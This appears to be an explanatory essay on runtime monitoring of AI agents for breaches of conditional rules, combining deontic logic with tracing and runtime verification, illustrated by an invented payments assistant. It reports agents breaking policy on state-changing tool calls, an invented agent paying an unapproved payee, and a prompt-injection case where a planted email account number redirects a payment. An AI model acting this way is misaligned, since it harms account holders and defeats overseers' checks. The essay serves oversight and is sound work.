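# Detecting breaches of conditional operating rules in running AI systems

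## Conditional rules, activity records and monitors

A conditional operating rule binds an AI system only in certain circumstances. For example, "If a payment fails, tell the account holder within ten minutes" requires nothing on a day when every payment goes through. Businesses now give rules like this to AI agents, meaning language models with access to software tools that move money, change bookings or send email. To detect a breach, someone has to work out from the record of the agent's activity whether the rule applied and, if so, whether the agent followed it. The methods draw on deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), research into groups of software agents governed by shared norms, and runtime verification (checking programs while they run).

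Operators usually write the rule into the model's instructions as plain text and rely on the model to follow it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how well this works on a simulated airline service desk. When the agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters, 66.3% of its tool calls that changed stored data broke the policy clauses encoded for scoring. A more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation lowered the figure to 36.8%. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, did worse on the stricter reading, at 86.9%. Neither model is near the late-2026 frontier, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for the strongest agents. The way these agents fail seems more likely to carry over. The agent finishes the customer's task, the tool executes the forbidden call without an error message, and nothing in the outcome reveals the breach.

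### What makes a rule conditional

An unconditional rule applies at every moment. The test suite *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which confronts customer-service agents with emotional users, includes such a rule in its policy for a bank agent, which must not disclose another client's data or act on it. A program that has the current client's identity can check this rule by looking at each action separately. The same policy also has a conditional rule that the agent must list the details of any change to the bank's database and get a clear "yes" from the user before making it. This rule does not apply to a conversation in which the agent only looks things up. When the agent does make a change, the evidence of compliance is earlier in the conversation, so a program cannot check the rule by looking at the change alone.

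A rule's trigger is the circumstance that brings its obligation or prohibition into force. (Much of the literature calls the rule a "conditional norm" and the breach a "violation".) In an example from *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions* (Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti, 2021), a driver who enters Milan's limited-traffic area between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. has to pay 6 euros within 24 hours. The entry is the trigger, and it also sets the deadline. Each entry creates a separate obligation, called an instance of the rule, so a driver who enters on Monday and again on Tuesday owes two payments with different deadlines. The paper also gives an example of a prohibition with a trigger, in which a person with a positive Covid-19 test is forbidden to leave the house for the next 15 days.

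Conditional rules are harder to check because no single observation is enough to establish a breach. To fault a driver, Milan has to establish that the car entered during the charging hours, that nobody paid for that entry, and that the 24 hours allowed for payment have passed. If the camera misses the car, the breach goes unnoticed. A clerk who checks the accounts after six hours will accuse drivers who still have eighteen hours to pay. The missing payment is the hardest part to establish because the accounts may be incomplete. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) points out that an event missing from computer records may not have arrived yet.

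The deadline is also part of what the rule means. Fornara and colleagues note that nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline, because they can always comply later. With a prohibition, someone breaches the rule by doing the forbidden thing before the period ends, and complies by refraining until then.

### What a running agent leaves on record

An agent works in a cycle. The model reads the user's message and writes a response, which may contain a tool call. A tool call names a function, such as one that makes a transfer, and gives its arguments, such as the payee and the amount. Software outside the model executes the call and returns a result, which the model reads before it writes again. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's observable behaviour as user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool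 results, and leaves out the model's internal reasoning. *Monitoring Compliance with E-Contracts and Norms* (Modgil, Oren and colleagues) likewise treats software agents under electronic contracts as black boxes. For rules about conduct, this omission matters little, because an agent's reasoning does not change whether the account holder got a message.

Each recorded item of behaviour is an event, and the ordered sequence of events is a trace. Commercial platforms routinely produce traces. OpenAI's developer guide *Integrations and observability* says that the company's agent software by default records every model call, every tool call with its output, handoffs between agents, and the automatic checks known as guardrails. OpenAI's *Tracing* says that each step also carries a start time, an end time and a status, and that each tool call carries its arguments and, when available, its result.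 In one recorded example on that page, a single request ran a main agent and two subagents for 1 minute 37 seconds and produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, some of them overlapping in time.

OpenAI assembles a trace only after the agent's turn has ended, so a program meant to catch a breach in progress has to read the live events instead. OpenAI also uses "trace" for the steps of a single turn, but checking a rule that looks back over 24 hours requires a trace that covers many turns and possibly many conversations.

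Approvals are another kind of event. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a system in which a developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption and holds the call. A person or an automatic policy then approves or rejects it, and the run resumes from where it stopped. This kind of approval has a definite place in the order of events. The bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* instead requires a "yes" in the chat, which a person or program has to recognise as consent to a particular change.

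Most events in a trace are irrelevant to any given rule. Kekatos and colleagues show this with a recorded run in which an agent searched a database, read from it, obtained confirmation for a deletion, and then deleted. Their rule required approval before a destructive action, so they dropped the search and the read and kept two events, an approval followed by a destructive action. The rule held. In another run, an agent exported data with no approval anywhere in the trace, and the check reported a breach.

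### Monitors and verdicts

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and gives a verdict on whether the agent has breached a rule. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, distinguish online monitoring, which follows the run event by event, from offline monitoring, which reads a stored trace. In their account, the monitor only detects breaches, and other software acts on the verdict to stop the agent or repair the damage.

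An online monitor sees only the events so far. If a rule forbids an act outright and the agent has not done it so far, declaring the rule satisfied would be premature, because the next event may be the forbidden act. Leucker and Schallhart therefore argue that a monitor needs three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. It should answer true or false only when no later events could overturn that verdict. For operating rules, the three verdicts become "no breach", "breach" and "unknown".

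In the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) derives the same three verdicts from what an observer can know. The monitor gives a definite verdict only if that verdict is right for every run that fits the observations so far. The verdict may be "unknown" because the deciding event is still to come, or because it has already happened where the monitor could not see it.

Modgil and colleagues also want a monitor to report when a rule comes into force and when it stops applying, not only when somebody breaks it. In one example, a supplier tells a buyer that goods are in stock, and the buyer's side then has seven days either to cancel the order or to accept it and pay, unless the supplier goes bankrupt. If the buyer's side has done nothing by day three, there is no breach to report, but the obligation is in force, and telling the buyer about it then is much more useful than reporting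 the breach on day eight.

### Checking one run and proving all of them

Engineers can also try to establish before the system runs whether it will comply. In model checking, a program takes a mathematical model of the system and examines every run that the model allows. In theorem proving, a person or a program proves mathematically, step by step, that the system complies. If either method succeeds, it rules out breaches in all runs, provided the model matches the real system. A monitor checks only whether the current run complies, but it needs no model of the system. Leucker and Schallhart count this among the main attractions of monitoring, since it makes monitoring possible for systems whose inner workings nobody can describe precisely.

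Language models are an extreme case of such systems. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking and information integrity, verifying a whole system in advance is currently impractical when it contains a large language model. The survey recommends runtime verification as a complement to advance proof, not as a replacement for it.

Proof is still possible for smaller parts of the system. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes guards that control which of an agent's tool calls go through. It includes a theorem, verified by the proof checker Lean, that every call a guard admits names a tool with a contract and holds valid authority for each of its effects. If the call needs approval, it also carries a confirmation that no earlier call has used up. The theorem holds however the model behaves, which is a stronger assurance than any amount of monitoring could give. But it applies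 only to admitted calls, so it does not cover an agent that breaks the rule about failed payments by making no call.

Leucker and Schallhart recommend running a monitor as a double check on security and safety-critical systems even where a proof exists, because a real implementation may behave slightly differently from the model that engineers proved correct.

### A payments assistant

Consider an invented assistant that makes payments for a bank's customers under three rules:

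- **Rule A.** The assistant must make no transfer to a payee whom the user has not approved in the past 24 hours.
- **Rule B.** When a transfer fails, the assistant must tell the account holder within 10 minutes.
- **Rule C.** If that notice is late, the assistant must open an incident ticket within 60 minutes of the missed deadline.

Rule A is a prohibition that applies to a payee whenever there has been no approval in the last 24 hours. Rules B and C are obligations, and a breach of Rule B triggers Rule C. Rules much like Rule A already appear in research on real agents. Yu and colleagues enforced one that permits payments only to parties whom the user has named or who appear in the transaction history. Kekatos and colleagues monitored a rule that requires consent within the 24 hours before a data export. The same export passed when the consent was 12 hours old and counted as a breach when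 it was 48 hours old.

One morning the assistant produces this trace:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The user approves payee P |
| 09:05 | A transfer to P fails |
| 09:25 | The assistant sends the account holder a notice of the failure |
| 09:40 | The assistant opens an incident ticket |
| 09:50 | The assistant makes a transfer to payee Q, whom the user has never approved |

The assistant breached Rule B at 09:15 and repaired that breach under Rule C. At 09:50 it breached Rule A.

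The transfer at 09:05 was permitted because the user had approved P five minutes earlier. Its failure triggered Rule B and set a deadline of 09:15. At 09:10, a monitor could only have returned "unknown" for this instance, since the notice might still have come in time. The deadline then passed without a notice. The trace has no event at 09:15, so a monitor that runs only when a new event arrives would have detected the breach ten minutes late, when it processed the notice.

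The missed deadline triggered Rule C, which gave the assistant until 10:15 to open a ticket, and it opened one 35 minutes early. The ticket compensates for the breach of Rule B but does not erase it, so a correct report lists both the breach and the ticket. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise proposes that a compensating action meets a separate expectation and leaves the earlier deviation on the record.

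The transfer to Q broke Rule A as soon as the assistant made it, and none of the three rules provides a repair. On its own, the call differs from the one at 09:05 only in the payee's name. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the transfers could likewise be told apart only by the events before them. In both, the agent read the inbox, looked up past transactions and sent money. One payment went to a supplier already in the transaction history, and the other to an account number that an attacker had planted in an email.

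## What counts as a breach of a conditional rule

A breach occurs when an obligation is in force and is not met. At 09:15 the payments assistant was obliged to have told the account holder about the failed transfer, and it had not done so. Deontic logicians write Oφ for "φ is obligatory", where φ stands for any statement, such as "the assistant notifies the account holder by 09:15". With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", a breach is Oφ ∧ ¬φ. A prohibition is an obligation that something not happen, so its breach is O¬φ ∧ φ.

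The formula Oφ ∧ ¬φ, which means that φ ought to have happened but did not, is consistent. It would be a contradiction only if everything obligatory came true, in the way that everything necessary is true. Ernst Mally's pioneering system of 1926 had this defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the system made what ought to be equivalent to what is, so no rule could be breached in it. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, mention a library database with the rule that borrowers return books within three weeks. If the designer enters the rule as a fact about all loans, a book that has been out for four weeks makes the records inconsistent. Entering it as an obligation lets the database contain both the rule and the overdue loan without inconsistency.

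### Standard deontic logic

The most studied system, standard deontic logic, takes O as basic and defines permission and prohibition from it:

- Pφ ("φ is permitted") means ¬O¬φ, so there is no obligation to avoid φ.
- Fφ ("φ is forbidden") means O¬φ.

Under axiom D, ¬(Oφ ∧ O¬φ), φ and its negation cannot both be obligatory. The axiom still allows breaches, in which φ is obligatory but false. Under axiom K, O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ), if it is obligatory that φ implies ψ, and φ is obligatory, then ψ is obligatory too.

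Logicians explain these axioms with possible worlds. For a running agent, a possible world is one possible run, from start to finish. Some of these runs are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them, and Oφ is true when φ holds in all the acceptable runs. Axiom D holds because there is always at least one acceptable run. A breach occurs when the actual run is not acceptable.

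The system also makes every logical consequence of an obligation obligatory. A monitor should instead test the rules as written, which is safer. In a puzzle that Alf Ross published in 1941, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it. Similarly, the assistant's obligation to notify the account holder implies an obligation to notify the account holder or delete the payment record. An assistant that deleted the record without notifying the account holder would meet the derived obligation but breach the original one.

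### Three ways to write the condition

Let c be "a transfer fails" and φ be "the assistant notifies the account holder within ten minutes". Rule B has the form "if c, then φ is obligatory", and there are three common ways to write that in logic.

The simplest way to write the rule is c → Oφ, where c means that a transfer fails and Oφ means that the assistant is obliged to send a notice. In ordinary logic, this formula is false only when c is true and Oφ is false. If no transfer fails, the monitor has no obligation to check and nothing to report. If one fails, Oφ follows, and a missing notice gives Oφ ∧ ¬φ, which is a breach. Both results are what an operator wants. The drawback is that the formula is true whenever c is false, whatever obligation follows the arrow. On a day without failures, it is therefore as true that a failed transfer obliges the assistant to close the customer's account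 as that it obliges the assistant to send a notice. This causes no false alarm, because c is false, but a program cannot use such formulas to work out what a failure would require.

O(c → φ) puts the whole conditional inside the obligation. On a day without failures, c → φ is true because c is false, so the monitor reports that the assistant has met its obligation. If a transfer fails and no notice follows, c → φ is false and the monitor reports a breach. But Oφ does not follow from O(c → φ) and c, so at 09:10 the monitor would have no basis for reporting that a notice was due, which Modgil and colleagues wanted monitors to report.

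This reading works worse for Rule C, which requires a ticket if the notice is late. Because a punctual notice is obligatory, the notice is on time in every acceptable run, so "if the notice is late, then ψ" is true by default in all of those runs for any ψ. The logic therefore implies both that a late notice must be followed by a ticket and that it must not be, so the assistant breaches one of these obligations whatever it does after a late notice.

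The remaining option is the dyadic (two-statement) operator O(φ|c), "φ is obligatory given c". *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out Bengt Hansson's 1969 account, in which worlds are ranked from better to worse and O(φ|c) is true when φ holds in all the best worlds where c holds. The truth of the rule no longer depends on whether a transfer has actually failed. Rule C also makes sense on this reading because, although every run with a late notice falls short of the best, those with a ticket are better than those without.

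Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent, in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*, write the breach of a dyadic rule as O(φ|c) ∧ c ∧ ¬φ, meaning that the rule holds, its trigger c occurred, and the required φ did not. A monitor that tests for all three conditions gives the right verdict, but one that waits for an unconditional Oφ may never report a breach. In Hansson's account, Oφ means that φ holds in the best worlds overall, and the trigger, such as a failed transfer, may not occur in those worlds.

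| Reading | c is false | c is true and φ fails |
|---|---|---|
| c → Oφ | No obligation, so no breach | φ is obligatory, so breach |
| O(c → φ) | Obligation met by default, so no breach | Breach of the whole conditional, with no separate obligation to do φ |
| O(φ\|c) | The rule holds but nothing is in force, so no breach | Breach, if the monitor tests the rule, the trigger and the failure together |

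Under the dyadic reading, the monitor has to evaluate the rule against its trigger alone and then compare the result with the rest of the record. A programmer might naturally ask instead what is obligatory given everything on record, but then the obligation disappears at the moment of the breach. By 09:15 the record includes the absence of a notice, so the monitor would test whether O(φ|c ∧ ¬φ) is true. It is false, because the best worlds without a notice are still worlds without a notice. Parent and van der Torre (2017) call this the violation detection problem in *Detachment in Normative Systems*.

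### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published four sentences that standard deontic logic cannot handle. With g for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", they are:

1. Jones ought to go. (Og)
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them. (O(g → t))
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them. (¬g → O¬t)
4. Jones does not go. (¬g)

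Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only when somebody has failed to meet another obligation. Rule C is the same kind of rule. The story is ordinary, and its four sentences seem consistent. None seems to follow from the others.

The formulas, however, are inconsistent. By axiom K, sentence 2 gives Og → Ot. Together with sentence 1, this gives Ot, which means that Jones ought to tell them. Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, which means that Jones ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out having both Ot and O¬t.

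Each conclusion comes from detachment, which means deriving an unconditional obligation from a conditional one. *Deontic detachment* relies on the condition being obligatory. For example, Jones ought to go, so he ought to do what is required of him if he goes. *Factual detachment* relies on the condition being true. Jones is not going, so he ought to do what is required of him if he stays at home.

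A monitor that applied both Ot and O¬t would flag Jones whatever he did. If he told the neighbours he was coming, he would breach O¬t, and if he did not, he would breach Ot. He has certainly breached Og, but an alarm about telling the neighbours would carry no information, because it would sound whether or not he told them.

Ciabattoni and colleagues give an example with the same structure, based on European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. It must erase data that it has processed unlawfully, and it must keep data that it has processed lawfully, by agreement with a customer. The company has processed some of the customer's data unlawfully. If both kinds of detachment are allowed, the company is at fault whether it erases the data or keeps it.

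Dropping axiom D makes the formulas consistent, but it does not help, because Ot and O¬t are both still derivable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, a single conflict of this kind makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden if the other rules of the standard system stay in place. The monitor would then have grounds to flag every act and every omission.

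Another repair is to write sentences 2 and 3 in the same form. If both have the form O(c → φ), sentence 3 follows from sentence 1. If both have the form c → Oφ, sentence 2 follows from sentence 4. Logicians reject both versions because neither sentence seems to follow from anything else in the story. The objection to the second version is less serious for a monitor, because a monitor that used c → Oφ throughout would still report the right breaches. It would derive that Jones ought to go and ought not to tell them he is coming, so it would report a breach when he stayed at home and another if he said he was coming.

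Even then, standard deontic logic has the odd result that Jones ought to go and not tell them he is coming, because it combines separate obligations into one. In a clearer example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody who breaks a promise ought to keep it and apologise for not keeping it. For the payments assistant, the combined obligation would be to send the notice on time and open a ticket about its lateness. A monitor avoids this absurdity by keeping the obligations separate.

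### Why a monitor needs factual detachment

A monitor has to derive the agent's obligations from what has happened. Rule B applies at 09:05 because a transfer has failed. Under deontic detachment, the rule would come into force only if transfers ought to fail, and nobody has such an obligation. The need for factual detachment is even clearer for contrary-to-duty rules such as Rule C. Its trigger is a late notice, which Rule B forbids, so by axiom D the trigger can never be obligatory. Rule C can therefore come into force only through factual detachment.

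Saint Croix and Thomason (2014), in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, defend factual detachment with a card game. Two cards lie on the table, exactly one of them is a face card, and Jones gets the better payoff for choosing it. If the left card is a queen, Jones should choose it, so once we learn that it is a queen, we conclude that he should choose it. Saint Croix and Thomason find little linguistic support for the formula O(c → φ), on which deontic detachment relies.

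The serious objections to factual detachment mostly concern events that have not happened yet. If today is Monday and I am going to break a promise on Friday, it seems wrong to conclude that I already ought to apologise, because I can still keep the promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted version that meets this objection by allowing detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it. Monitors usually satisfy this restriction because the events they record are in the past. Chisholm's example is harder because Jones would naturally phone before setting out. While he could still go, a cautious monitor would report "unknown" about the phone call.

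James Forrester's "gentle murderer" (1984) raises a different difficulty. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. He kills her. Factual detachment gives an obligation to kill her gently, and since killing gently is killing, it follows in standard deontic logic that Smith ought to kill her. McNamara and Prakken report one diagnosis, on which only the gentleness is obligatory and the killing is part of the circumstances. By the same reasoning, a rule for late notices should require the notice to give a reason for the delay. If it required "a late notice with a reason", an obligation to be late could follow.

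Deontic detachment is still useful before anything has happened. Saint Croix and Thomason give the example of a workplace where employees ought to work on weekdays that are not holidays and ought to be paid for every day they work. A manager can reasonably conclude that the company ought to pay them for those weekdays, and can budget for it. But if an employee stays at home one Tuesday, an auditor who accuses the company of failing to pay for that day has used the wrong kind of detachment. I would not let a monitor report a breach based on deontic detachment alone.

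### How dyadic and input/output logics respond

Hansson's account keeps deontic detachment and gives up unrestricted factual detachment. Adding restricted factual detachment does not solve the problem. In the data protection case, Ciabattoni and colleagues show that if the logic treats the unlawful processing as settled, both "erase" and "do not erase" become obligatory. This leads to a contradiction in two of the three dyadic systems they study. The weakest system stays consistent, but every unconditional obligation can then be derived in it.

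Ciabattoni and colleagues distinguish the *context of deliberation*, in which one takes the settled facts as given and decides what to do now, from the *context of judgment*, in which one assesses the settled facts themselves. A monitor works mainly in the context of judgment. This distinction answers the reply that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so the obligation to process data lawfully no longer applies once the unlawful processing is settled. Setting that obligation aside is sensible when a company is deciding what to do next, but it makes the breach undetectable because it removes the obligation that the company breached.

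Their own solution introduces a second obligation operator that records the fact from which an obligation was detached. "Erase the data" becomes obligatory *because the processing was unlawful*. This requires that the dyadic rule be true, that the triggering fact be true but could have been false, and that both complying and not complying were possible given that fact. "Keep the data" remains only as an obligation of the older kind, which holds when one knows nothing about what happened. The two no longer contradict each other because they use different operators. A monitor can then report the company for failing to erase the data and ignore the obligation to keep it.

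In input/output logic, a rule is a pair (a, x), where a is a condition and x is what the rule requires under it. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, use pairs instead of formulas because they hold that it makes no sense to call a rule true or false. In the simplest version, the logic takes the known facts and their logical consequences, finds every pair whose condition is among them, and returns the requirements of those pairs and the logical consequences of those requirements. Factual detachment is therefore built in, and the procedure is close to that of an ordinary rule engine.

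Contrary-to-duty rules can still produce conflicting requirements. In an example that Makinson and van der Torre adapt from Prakken and Sergot, a holiday cottage must have neither a fence nor a dog, but if it has a dog, it must have both a fence and a warning sign. When the cottage has a dog, the simple version returns "fence" and "sign" from the second rule. It also returns "no fence" from the first rule, which is unconditional and so applies even when there is a dog. The owner is therefore in breach with or without a fence, even though this version uses no deontic detachment. Time stamps don't resolve the conflict either, because the dog and the fence are there at the same time.

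Makinson and van der Torre respond by cutting the rules back to the largest sets whose requirements are consistent with the facts. The rule against dogs and fences is inconsistent with the presence of a dog, so they drop it, leaving the requirement of a fence and a sign. This establishes what the owner should do now, but like the reply about impossibility, it discards the breached rule. A monitor therefore has to check separately, for each original pair, whether the condition occurred and the requirement failed. An owner with a dog, a fence and a sign has breached the first rule and complied with the second.

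Even that result depends on how the author divides the rulebook. If "neither a fence nor a dog" becomes two rules, "no fence" and "no dog", then an owner who puts up the required fence breaches the rule against fences. The cutting-back method also gives a different result: two largest sets of rules, one requiring a fence and a sign and the other requiring no fence. Makinson and van der Torre leave open whether this dependence on wording is a virtue or a vice. It is a practical hazard for somebody writing rules for an agent, since an edit that seems cosmetic can create a breach. The remedy is to state explicitly that the requirement for cottages with dogs is an exception to the ban on fences.

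### Labelling each breach

Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently developed another approach, which translates obligations into statements about violations. Let v mean "a violation has occurred" and □ mean "necessarily". The obligation Oφ is then defined as □(¬φ → v), meaning that necessarily, if φ fails, a violation has occurred. An additional axiom makes it possible for no violation to occur. This definition may be circular, since v already seems to involve the idea of an obligation, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that its formal usefulness does not depend on settling that. The approach suits software because a programmer can treat v as a flag. For a conditional rule with trigger c and requirement φ, the formula becomes □(c ∧ ¬φ → v), so the monitor raises the flag when the trigger has occurred and the requirement has failed.

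A single flag is not enough, because once it is raised it can't register another breach. The missed notice raises v at 09:15, so v doesn't change when the assistant commits the more serious breach of sending money to payee Q at 09:50. The same problem affects Rule C. A missing ticket should raise v, but v is already raised, so runs with and without a ticket look the same.

The first improvement is to give every rule its own flag. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, trace this idea to a 1994 paper by Dignum, Meyer and Wieringa, who numbered the violations by rule and showed that this simple change lets the logic deal with some contrary-to-duty obligations. Chisholm's story shows how it works:

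- □(¬g → v₁): staying at home raises flag 1.
- □(g ∧ ¬t → v₂): going without telling the neighbours raises flag 2.
- □(¬g ∧ t → v₃): staying at home after telling them he is coming raises flag 3.

Suppose the monitor raises a flag only when one of these formulas requires it. If Jones stays at home and says nothing, only flag 1 goes up. If he stays at home after saying he is coming, flags 1 and 3 go up. The formulas are consistent, and the monitor distinguishes the better conduct from the worse while recording Jones's failure to go in both cases.

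Numbering violation flags by rule still fails when somebody breaches the same rule twice. In Mellema and Dignum's example, a tenant who misses the rent payments for May and June has breached one rule twice, but a flag raised in May cannot register the June breach. Their violation operator therefore records the rule, the agent, the time the obligation began and the time of the violation. It has separate versions for doing something forbidden and for failing to do something required. Once a violation is true, it stays true for the rest of the run, so a program that should react only once must check whether the recorded time of the violation is the current time.

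These labels are not quite enough for the payments assistant. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their definition of obligation does not allow one rule to create two obligations with different deadlines at the same time. Under that definition, the tenant does not owe June's rent until May's rent is paid or its deadline has passed. That may be tolerable for rent, but the obligations created by failed transfers can overlap. If transfer 1 fails at 09:05 and transfer 2 at 09:07, the assistant owes two notices, due at 09:15 and 09:17. Two transfers could also fail at the same instant, and then the times would not distinguish them.

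The label therefore needs to identify the instance, including its triggering event and relevant data, here the transfer's reference number. Suppose the assistant sends two notices at 09:12, both about transfer 2. Mellema and Dignum's test for omissions compares the number of required acts with the number of deadlines. A monitor that counted notices this way would find two notices for two failures and report no breach. A monitor that labels each instance would match the notices to the transfers, raising the flag for Rule B and transfer 1 at 09:15 and none for transfer 2. The same label must be used for Rule C, because the assistant now owes a ticket about transfer 1, and one about transfer 2 would not meet the obligation.

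## Fixing when an obligation starts, ends and is breached

A monitor that labels each instance still needs criteria for when that instance begins, when it ends, and which moments in between count. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, sorts obligations by these features. His definitions are mainly for checking business processes before they run, but he also applies them to logs of business events.

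The definitions use two functions of a trace t and a position n in it. Force(t, n) is the set of obligations in force at n, and State(t, n) is the set of facts that hold at n. In the table, o is an obligation, and n and m are the first and last positions at which it is in force.

| Kind of obligation | Condition for a breach |
|---|---|
| Punctual (in force at n only) | o ∉ State(t, n) |
| Achievement, non-preemptive | o ∉ State(t, k) for every k with n ≤ k ≤ m |
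| Achievement, preemptive | o ∉ State(t, k) for every k ≤ m |
| Maintenance | o ∉ State(t, k) for some k with n ≤ k ≤ m |
| Perdurant | o ∉ State(t, j) for every j ≤ k, where k is the deadline and n < k < m |

Most of the examples come from Australia's 2012 consumer code for telecommunications. A supplier must immediately acknowledge a complaint made in person or by telephone, which is a punctual obligation. The supplier has two working days to acknowledge a complaint made by email, which is an achievement obligation because one acknowledgement at any point in that period is enough. It is also non-preemptive, because the supplier cannot acknowledge a complaint before it arrives.

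Preemptive obligations allow the agent to comply before the event that makes compliance necessary. For example, Australia's 2006 law against money laundering requires a report on certain movements of physical currency at any time before the movement takes place.

A maintenance obligation must be met throughout the period it is in force. For example, a supplier must not take credit management action over a disputed amount while a complaint about it is unresolved. A single such action is a breach, even if the supplier complied on every other day. In the classification, prohibitions are usually maintenance obligations.

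A perdurant obligation remains in force after it is breached. A supplier that misses the two-day deadline has broken the code and still has to acknowledge the complaint. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, contrast a debt, which the debtor still owes after the due date, with a wedding cake, which is no use after the wedding. Governatori's formula for this case requires only some position k inside the interval, and he explains only in prose that k is the deadline. Without that explanation, a supplier who answered an email after one day could count as late.

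Governatori and an industry partner tested his software on the code's complaints section. The encoding contained 90 distinct achievement obligations, 11 maintenance obligations and 5 punctual ones. Of the achievement obligations, 41 were preemptive and only 5 were non-perdurant. This suggests that a missed deadline rarely ends the duty, though the evidence comes from one section of one code.

### Classifying Rules A, B and C

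Rule B, which requires a notice within 10 minutes of a failed transfer, is an achievement obligation. It is non-preemptive, because there is nothing to report until the transfer fails. Its wording leaves open whether the assistant still owes the notice after 10 minutes. An operator would almost certainly want the duty to continue, because the customer still needs to know that the payment failed. If the duty lapsed at the deadline, the assistant could open the incident ticket, never contact the customer, and have no remaining obligation.

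Rule C, which requires a ticket within 60 minutes of the missed deadline, is also an achievement obligation, and it is perdurant for the same reason. Whether an early ticket should count is a harder question, discussed below.

Rule A is a maintenance obligation that requires the assistant to make no transfers to an unapproved payee. It was in force all morning for payee Q. For payee P, it stopped at 09:00, when the user gave approval, and would resume 24 hours later.

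Governatori's positions count entries in a record, not minutes, and the assistant's record has no entry at 09:15. Azzopardi and Pace (2024), in *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata*, remark that the literature combining norms with real-time constraints is much sparser than the literature on discrete time. A simple repair is to add an entry when the timer for the failed transfer runs out:

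| Position | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | The user approves payee P |
| 2 | 09:05 | A transfer to P fails |
| 3 | 09:15 | Ten minutes have passed since the failure |
| 4 | 09:25 | The assistant sends the notice |
| 5 | 09:40 | The assistant opens a ticket |
| 6 | 09:50 | The assistant makes a transfer to Q |

If Rule B is perdurant, it is in force from position 2 to position 4, with its deadline at position 3. No notice has appeared by position 3, so the assistant is in breach there. The notice at position 4 ends the obligation, but the breach stays on record. A monitor should keep the times of both the breach and the notice, because the consequences may depend on the delay. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk mention a student assignment that loses marks for each day it is late.

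### A conditional rule as a tuple

In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014) write a conditional obligation as (c, O(φ), d) and a conditional prohibition as (c, P(φ), d), where c is the trigger, φ is what is required or forbidden, and d is the deadline. P stands for "prohibited" here, whereas in standard deontic logic it stands for "permitted". The full tuple has a fourth element, the sanction, which they omit when discussing monitoring.

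All three parts are conditions that are true or false in each state of the trace, so a deadline can be an event as well as a time. For example, a seller might have to hand over a receipt before the buyer leaves the shop.

The obligation is detached, meaning it comes into force, in a state where c is true. It stays in force even if c stops being true, which matters for Rule B because the failure is over in an instant but the duty to report it lasts for minutes. The agent obeys the obligation if the trace reaches φ with no earlier d, and breaches it if d comes first. For a prohibition, the order is reversed. The obligation or prohibition is annulled in the state after the agent obeys or breaches it, unless c brings it into force again in that state.

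So a single tuple describes a non-perdurant obligation, one that ends when it is breached. An operator who wants the late notice to remain due can add a second tuple that is triggered when the deadline is missed. The second tuple needs its own deadline.

If condition c never becomes true, the tuple creates no obligation, whereas *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) counts the obligation as fulfilled. This choice changes the compliance rate but not the number of breaches. Suppose an assistant must report failed transfers, and in one month it has a single failure that it never reports. Its compliance rate is zero if only triggered obligations count, and close to 100% if every moment without a failure counts as a success.

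Whether a rule is written as an obligation or a prohibition can change when it is breached. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a road with a 60 mph limit between positions 1 and 3 and a speed reading at position 2. The rule can be written as a prohibition on doing 70 or 80 at position 2, or as an obligation to do 60 there, each with position 3 as the deadline. A car that does 70 at position 2 breaches the prohibition there, but breaches the obligation only at position 3, when it can no longer comply. The prohibition therefore allows earlier detection, which is useful when an agent can do lasting damage.

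### The breach formula

In words, an agent breaches an obligation in a state where the deadline holds, the required act is missing, and the trigger either holds now or held earlier, with neither the act nor the deadline since then. In symbols:

d ∧ ¬φ ∧ ((Y(¬φ ∧ ¬d) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬d)) ∨ c)

Y means "in the previous state" and S means "since". A S B is true if B holds now, or if B held in an earlier state and A has held in every state after that one, up to and including the present. The formula refers only to the present and the past, so a monitor can evaluate it without waiting for later events.

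For Rule B, c is "a transfer fails", φ is "the assistant sends the notice", and d is "ten minutes have passed since the failure". At position 3, d is true and φ is false. At position 2, immediately before it, c is true and both φ and d are false. The whole formula is therefore true at position 3, so the breach occurs at 09:15. The formula is false at position 2 because the deadline has not arrived, and at position 4 because the assistant sends the notice there. If the assistant had sent the notice at 09:12, that entry would have come between the failure and the timer, and the formula would have been false at 09:15 as well.

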